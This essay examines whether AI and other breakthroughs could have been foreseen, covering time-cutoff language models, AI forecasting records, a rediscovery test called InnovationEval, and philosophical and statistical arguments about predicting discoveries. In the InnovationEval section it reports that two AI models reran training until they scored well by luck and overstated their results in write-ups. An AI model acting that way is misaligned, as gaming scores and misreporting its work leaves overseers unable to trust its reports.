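The surest way to stop a model from using knowledge of an outcome is to train it from scratch on earlier text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several families of such models. ChronoGPT has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. TiMaGPT has twelve models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022, so the training data for the earliest should contain nothing about the ImageNet result of 2012. But each TiMaGPT model is about the size of the smallest GPT-2, with less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, so it is too small to judge well whether neural networks were about to succeed.

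Larger models exist for much earlier dates. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text published before 1931. They measured how improbable nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were under the model. Improbability rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Part of the rise may come from vocabulary, since even a reader who had expected space travel would not have expected the name "NASA". *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports a similar check with 2,344 events, in which the model's knowledge broadly reflected its cutoff.

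Some later information still reached Talkie. It has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany because the filter missed some later text. A modern Claude model also graded Talkie's answers during its conversational training.

Demis Hassabis has asked whether a model with a cutoff of 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such rediscoveries to test whether AI can do transformative science. Talkie is far from that level. When Levine and colleagues showed it examples of computer programs, which did not exist in 1930, it could only write one-line programs and make small changes to the examples. Given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

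An early cutoff leaves a model less text to learn from, and scanning errors spoil much of that text. For judging which machine learning breakthroughs could have been foreseen, a capable model whose training text ends in 2011 or 2018 would be more informative than a larger one whose text ends in 1930.

### Are AI forecasters worth asking?

Hiding the outcome achieves little if the judge forecasts badly. Until 2025, AI forecasters were clearly worse than skilled people. Wilson reports the average score per question that the best bots, as a team, earned against the professionals in the Metaculus tournaments. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well.

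| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Chance could explain both gaps in 2026. Only the best bots did this well. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 in the summer, and professionals still took the top four individual places.

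The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people, but he has since changed his mind. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he cites the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that the best AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on its benchmark, ForecastBench. He works with a company that builds AI forecasters. Good Judgment, which has the opposite interest because it sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that sports databases or climate records can settle many of the benchmark's questions, and that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it could see.

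The best AI forecasters are worth consulting on ordinary questions that resolve within months, but they can badly misjudge a breakthrough, as a Claude model did when it gave the Riemann hypothesis a 0.05% chance. The best forecasters are also the newest models, so their training data covers almost every breakthrough that a historian would want to test. Models whose training data leaves out those breakthroughs are mostly too weak to judge them.

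### Reinventing a method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether a model can produce an advance rather than predict it. Owen and Bye (2026) describe the test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. The target was SDPO, a training technique recently invented by humans in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and was told to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one.

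GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, apparently by copying older methods. Its method also slowed training, and it achieved 15% of the gain when training times were similar. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until they got better scores by luck, and both overstated the novelty and success of their results in their write-ups.

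If a model fails to find SDPO without exposure to the paper, that is weak evidence that the idea was hard to foresee from the earlier literature. Newer models that had probably been exposed to the paper also failed to match its results. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a partial copy of the method, while Fable 5.1 started implementing SDPO but abandoned it after several bad experiments.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a related test, in which agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' authors graded the work. The agents did all the engineering but fell short of doing open-ended research. Using unpublished work keeps the answer out of the training data, but it leaves the grading to people who already have their own answer and may undervalue a good one that looks different.

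Foreseeing an advance is also easier than making it. Brundage estimated AlphaGo's strength against Lee Sedol quite well from public figures, though he could not have built the program. Someone in 2025 with no idea how a better training method would work could still have predicted that one would appear within a year. Testing that forecast would mean asking a model for the probability and likely size of the gain, which InnovationEval did not do.

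A successful rediscovery would be more informative, because it would show that the ingredients were available and roughly how much work it took to combine them. The testers would still need to count the failed attempts, because they know the answer and can pick the one good idea out of a thousand, which researchers at the time could not do. A fairer test would make the model choose its best idea before anyone compares its ideas with the published method. It would also include problems that researchers tried to solve and abandoned, to show how often the model is just as confident about an idea that fails.

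## What theory says about predicting discoveries, and how confident a forecast can be

Hiding the outcome from a judge makes sense only if earlier evidence can point to a discovery. Some philosophers have argued that it can't when the discovery is a new idea, because anyone who could say exactly what the idea was would already have discovered it.

### Predicting the wheel

Karl Popper, a philosopher of science, made this argument in 1957, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. He was arguing against theories, above all Marxism, that claimed to predict the course of history. According to Mises Wire's summary, he reasoned that the growth of knowledge influences history, that nobody can predict that growth by rational methods, and that nobody can therefore predict history. The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Popper defended it by arguing that people cannot anticipate today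 what they will know only tomorrow, and that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own results before it reaches them.

Alasdair MacIntyre argues in *After Virtue* (1981) that nobody can predict an invention like the wheel, because a forecaster has to say what it is, and saying what it is amounts to inventing it. In his example, somebody in the Stone Age predicts that people will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is, and by describing the rim, the spokes and the hub, the forecaster invents it.

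This argument applies to a prediction that contains the whole idea. But the same forecaster could have predicted that within ten years somebody would find a way for two people to move a load that took six people at the time. That forecast has a deadline and can be tested, and it doesn't describe a wheel.

People could state the goals of many machine learning breakthroughs long before anyone knew how to reach them. The ImageNet contest had rules before anyone had built a neural network that could win it, and in mathematics, Riemann published his conjecture in 1859. A forecaster could put a probability and a date on a win in the contest or a proof of the conjecture while knowing nothing about the method. The wheel argument has more force against forecasts of a method. Nobody in 2010 could have asked how likely the transformer was to appear by 2017, because writing that question would have required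 knowing the design. There are exceptions, since a method can be in print for decades before it works well. Anyone who had read the 1986 paper on backpropagation could have estimated whether and when the method was likely to succeed.

Popper's point about predictors has a similar limit. A mathematician can't foresee her full proof without having it, but an outsider can forecast when she will finish without knowing the proof. Insurers predict how many houses will burn next year without knowing which ones. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes Popper himself as writing, in the same preface, that his argument allows predictions that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. The forecast about Go and a rich laboratory was conditional in this way.

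Part of the argument is right. Anyone who in 2025 gave a 90% chance to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by 2030 had to be at least 90% sure that the hypothesis was true, so the forecast already contained some of the discovery. But it was only a small part, since most number theorists had believed the hypothesis for decades without being able to prove it. Someone who predicts only that a question will be answered by 2030, without saying what the answer will be, commits to even less.

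MacIntyre had other reasons for doubting predictions about people, which he explored in a 1972 lecture, *The Sources of Unpredictability in Human Affairs*. In *After Virtue* he points out that people can't predict decisions they have not yet made, and that rivals try to outguess one another. These reasons bear more directly on predicting dates than the example of the wheel does. Until a company has decided whether to fund a project, even its own staff can only give a probability that the project will succeed by a certain year.

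### Discoveries that seem to have been due

Several people often make the same discovery independently, which suggests that at least some discoveries can be foreseen. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for the telephone within hours of each other. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they thought an invention was inevitable once its preconditions were in place, regardless of who the inventor was, but also unknowable in advance.

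Merton (1963) argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators turn their attention to the problem. He thought it fitting that scholars had independently rediscovered this idea for centuries.

A forecaster can check Merton's conditions before a discovery happens. By 2011 the ImageNet result met all of them except researchers' attention, because few people in computer vision were working on neural networks. The conditions therefore make the breakthrough look close, but they don't show whether it was one year away or ten. Backpropagation is a reason not to read too much into them, because at least three people worked it out between 1970 and 1982 and the work of the first two changed almost nothing.

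Merton also made the bolder claim that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", in a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*. On this view, a discovery has only one discoverer because that person published before others could reach it. The historian John Hedley Brooke counts scientists' anxiety about priority among the more plausible arguments for the claim, since people who thought nobody else was close would not need to hurry. But the claim is very hard to refute, because other researchers stop looking for a result once it is public, so nobody learns whether they would have found it. *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries* notes that one can hardly verify a true one-off unless people neglected it for a long time, as they did Mendel's work on heredity, which several scientists eventually rediscovered.

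Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* explains that the lists show that independent discovery happens, but not how often, because nobody counted the discoveries made only once. Studies that do count them find low rates. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists and mathematicians, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their career, but only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the rate would be about 2.5% per project. In structural biology, where a central database records almost every protein model, the rate was 2.9%.

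Clancy then estimates how long the world might wait if the first discoverer gave up. If there is a 2% to 3% chance each year that someone else publishes the idea, there is a 54% to 67% chance that nobody does within 20 years. An example from the Cold War gives this estimate some support. When the Soviet Union opened up, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis got help with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, in an area that Soviet mathematicians had studied extensively.

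The lists also leave out ideas that nobody found, which matter most to a forecaster. Merton's model gives a sense of how many there could be. It assumes that the number of people who independently find each possible result follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, unrelated events. If each result has *m* finders on average, the chance that nobody finds a given result is *e*⁻ᵐ. *m* must be about 0.06 for 2.9% of the results that somebody found to have two or more finders, which means that about 94% of the possible results went unfound.

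That figure is surely too pessimistic for famous problems, because the model treats every result as equally attractive. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) examined 12,564 influential papers that had largely replaced an older paper on the same subject, and counted papers as multiples if they had replaced the same older paper. The counts had a long tail rather than a Poisson distribution, with a few problems attracting far more successful solutions than the model predicts. They conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions. Their sample doesn't fully support that, because it included only papers with at least 100 citations and excluded problems that looked ready to be solved but weren't.

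Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas people know will be big, and uncommon for the rest. This fits the machine-learning cases fairly well. Two rival teams were closing in on the Navier-Stokes problem in September 2026, so the solution didn't depend on one particular team succeeding. An obscure training trick might be found only if one person has time to try it.

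### Why the builders may not see it coming

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that even the people working on a breakthrough often don't notice when it is due. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with roughly human abilities in all areas.

The title comes from a 1968 psychology experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke, apparently because they were afraid of looking foolish. Yudkowsky writes that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone who hears it knows that leaving is socially acceptable. He expected no equivalent for AGI, since people could dispute every sign until the machine was running.

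His evidence that builders misjudge their own progress is mainly two stories. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he produced the first one.

Yudkowsky suggests that "fifty years" often just means "I don't see how to do it." A researcher can feel this way whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two. People outside the leading project are even worse placed to predict the date, because it depends on what the best-informed people know, and outsiders tend to judge by what they know themselves. Researchers also judge difficulty by today's tools. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how old a feat had to be before one graduate student could reproduce it in a week, and the most common answer was five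 years.

He also describes asking a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One answer was a robot emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other was a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Programs then scored 50% to 60% on these puzzles, and a few months later one reached about 70%. The Winograd prediction seems to have been right, but only just, since the two years ran out around the end of 2018 and several language models passed 90% during 2019.

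The historical examples are weaker than they look. Wilbur Wright told the story about himself in a speech in 1908, so it is a famous man's recollection of how wrong he had been. He had made the remark after a discouraging summer of glider trials. That autumn the brothers built a wind tunnel and measured lift for themselves, and by the end of 1902 they had a glider they could control. Anyone with access to their notebooks could by then have expected a powered flight fairly soon. Fermi's 90% confidence, put the other way round, was a 10% chance, and events with a 10% chance do happen. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had applied for a patent on a chain reaction in 1934, was urging him to take the idea more seriously. (Yudkowsky also believes that Fermi later put useful fission power fifty years away, but admits he did not keep the citation.)

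Both stories are well known because the machine was built. A fair test would collect every prediction that something was fifty years away and count how many of those things arrived within five. In a 2017 MetaFilter thread titled *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, a reader objected that AI had the opposite problem, having been "ten years away for much longer than I have been alive". The Fifth Generation project and the driverless cars predicted for 2021 are examples of this problem. People also foresaw some breakthroughs, such as the computer chess victory of 1997, which followed from a curve that anyone could plot.

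The argument also can't show that a breakthrough is near. If experts say "I don't see how" equally often whether a breakthrough is near or far, their saying so doesn't make it more or less likely. Experts don't see how to build a perpetual motion machine either, and a commenter under the essay remarks that the space industry has no fire alarm for an alien invasion. The same reasoning would support any surprise, so forecasters can't use it to decide which ones to expect.

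In practice, the experts' doubts are probably mild evidence that a breakthrough is a long way off. Suppose, to use invented figures, that experts see no path 95% of the time when the breakthrough is decades off, and 60% of the time when it is two years off. Someone who started with a 10% chance of it being two years off should lower that to about 7% on hearing that they see no path. James Maynard's remark in August 2026 that he saw no pathway to the Riemann hypothesis was evidence of this kind, and it would have been a mistake to ignore it or to treat it as conclusive.

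In the essay, Yudkowsky wanted people to start work on AGI safety without waiting for a signal. His case requires only a non-negligible chance that AGI was near, and he doesn't claim it was imminent. But he harshly criticizes other people's confident denials, and his own statement that "there isn't going to be a fire alarm. Period" is also a confident denial.

So far it has held up fairly well. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* gives a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad as an example of a possible alarm, provided people widely agreed on what it meant. AI reached that standard in July 2025, but no such agreement followed. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni has proposed watching for "canaries", such as self-driving cars and AI doctors, whose arrival would warn of human-level AI. According to one reply in the forum discussion *New article from Oren Etzioni*, this works only if the warning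 comes well before the event. It is also hard to tell when a warning has arrived, since an optimist and a sceptic could each cite the driverless taxis of 2026 in support.

### What a surprise is worth as evidence

An error of forty-eight years, like Wilbur Wright's, sounds enormous. How bad it really is depends on the chance that "fifty years away" leaves for the next few years. The simplest assumption is that the event has the same chance of happening every year until it happens. If the median is *m* years away, the chance that it happens within the first *t* years is

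*P* = 1 − 0.5^(*t*/*m*)

A median of fifty years then implies a 2.7% chance of a discovery in the first two years. Just before the Riemann hypothesis was resolved, Metaculus showed a date about nine years away, which implies a chance of 1 − 0.5^(1/9), or about 7%, in the first year. An event with a 7% chance is not extraordinary, so the early proof doesn't by itself refute the forecast. A forecast with a median of three years would have given the first year 21%, so the proof is evidence for that forecast over the Metaculus one by a ratio of a little under three to one.

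A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay compares waiting for a discovery to rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up. The expected wait is 20 rolls, and it is still 20 rolls just before the roll that produces the 1. A forecaster who says "about 20 more" at that moment has made no mistake, even if the forecast looks foolish afterwards, because nobody knew the next roll would be a 1.

The constant yearly chance is a strong assumption, though. Suppose instead that the breakthrough needed three successive steps, each with its own constant chance, and that the median was still nine years. The chance of completing all three steps in the first year would then be only 0.35%, so an arrival that early would be good evidence that the forecaster had misjudged how much work remained. Because the median is the same in both cases, a forecaster who wants to be judged fairly should also state the chance for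 the next year or two.

Even when each possible breakthrough is unlikely, it can be likely that at least one will happen. If 50 possible breakthroughs each have an independent 3% chance of happening this year, the chance that none happens is 0.97⁵⁰, or 22%, so the chance of at least one is 78%. Someone who predicts that each one won't happen will be right about 97% of them on average, but will probably still be wrong about at least one.

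Real breakthroughs are not independent, because many draw on the same hardware and models. Suppose one year in five is a fast year, in which each item has an 11% chance, and each has a 1% chance in the other four years. The average chance is still 3%.

| How the 50 breakthroughs are related | Average number a year | Chance of at least one | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.5 | 78% | 2% |
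| One year in five is fast | 1.5 | 52% | 13% |
| All happen together or none does | 1.5 | 3% | 3% |

Correlation makes quiet years more common, and also makes several surprises more likely to come at once, as they did in mathematics in 2026. One surprise should also raise the forecasts for the other items. In the middle row, if one particular item comes true, the chance that this is a fast year rises from 20% to 73%, and the probability of each of the other 49 items rises from 3% to about 8%.

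The calculation only means something if the list exists beforehand. People who decide in December what counted as a breakthrough will always find one.

A surprise can also help to compare forecasters, though one case is limited evidence. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 and experts gave it 8.6%. It happened, which favours the experts by 8.6 to 2.3, or about 3.7 to one. An observer with no earlier preference between the two figures should now be 79% confident in the experts' figure. One who had trusted the superforecasters three times as much, because of their long record on other subjects, should now lean only slightly towards the experts. Neither figure looks especially good, since a forecast of 50% would beat the experts' by almost six to one.

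If AI had failed to win gold, the outcome would have favoured the superforecasters by only 97.7 to 91.4, or 1.07 to one. It would take about twenty independent questions of that sort, all with nothing happening, to cancel out the one medal. People remember the medal but not those questions, so only a full record would show the small advantage that a forecaster who gives low probabilities may have earned on each of them.

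### Denying, dating and leaving room

Faced with this uncertainty, some forecasters confidently deny that a breakthrough will come soon, some name a date, and some spread their probability over many years. To compare them, suppose a denier gives the breakthrough a total chance of 1% over the next ten years. A second forecaster gives years 3 and 4 a combined chance of 80%. A third uses the constant yearly chance with a median of nine years. The table shows the probability each had given to what actually happened.

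| When the breakthrough comes | Denier | Named date | Wide range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.1% | 2% | 7.4% |
| Year 3 | 0.1% | 40% | 6.4% |
| Year 9 | 0.1% | 2% | 4.0% |
| After year 10 | 99% | 4% | 46% |

If ten years pass without the breakthrough, the denier beats the wide range by about two to one. If it comes in the first year, the denier loses by 74 to one. The named date beats the wide range by six to one when it is right, and loses by almost twelve to one if the breakthrough doesn't come within ten years. In these cases, the wide range loses to a good guess by six to one at most.

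This means that a confident denial needs very good reasons, which a long enough track record could provide. When someone has denied *n* comparable events and none has happened, statisticians put the highest plausible rate at about 3/*n*, because a higher rate would have had at least a 95% chance of producing one or more events. It therefore takes about 300 correct denials in a row to support a rate of 1%, and about 3,000 to support 0.1%. Nobody has a record that long for breakthroughs in machine learning.

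A very low probability has to rest instead on knowledge of a particular obstacle. For example, the Clay Mathematics Institute has a two-year waiting period, so anyone could safely say in December 2025 that it would not pay out during 2027 for a proof that nobody had yet published. A short deadline and a large gap between the current score and the target are weaker grounds, and being unable to see how anyone could do it is weaker still. The panellist who relied on the deadline and the gap to rule out high scores on Winograd schemas came close to being wrong.

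Predicting a date takes a different sort of knowledge, namely how far the work has progressed. In late 2022, OpenAI's staff could predict the release date of GPT-4 fairly closely because they already had the model. In November 1942, Fermi could have said roughly when the first nuclear reactor would start because his team was already building it. Outsiders seldom have this knowledge, though a long, steady trend can partly make up for the lack of it when the event is a score or rating that the trend measures.

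The wide range suits most other cases, and Yudkowsky guesses that the good forecasters of flight and fission were those who said it "could be tomorrow, could be decades". But anyone can say this about anything, and a person who gives every unsolved problem the same range is like a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning. The forecaster still has to choose a median, and moving it from nine years to thirty-four cuts the chance for the first year from 7% to 2%. The forecaster also has to update the range when new evidence appears. Anyone whose range for the Riemann hypothesis did not change after OpenAI's ⅜ result of 6 October 2026 had missed the most useful public evidence of the year.
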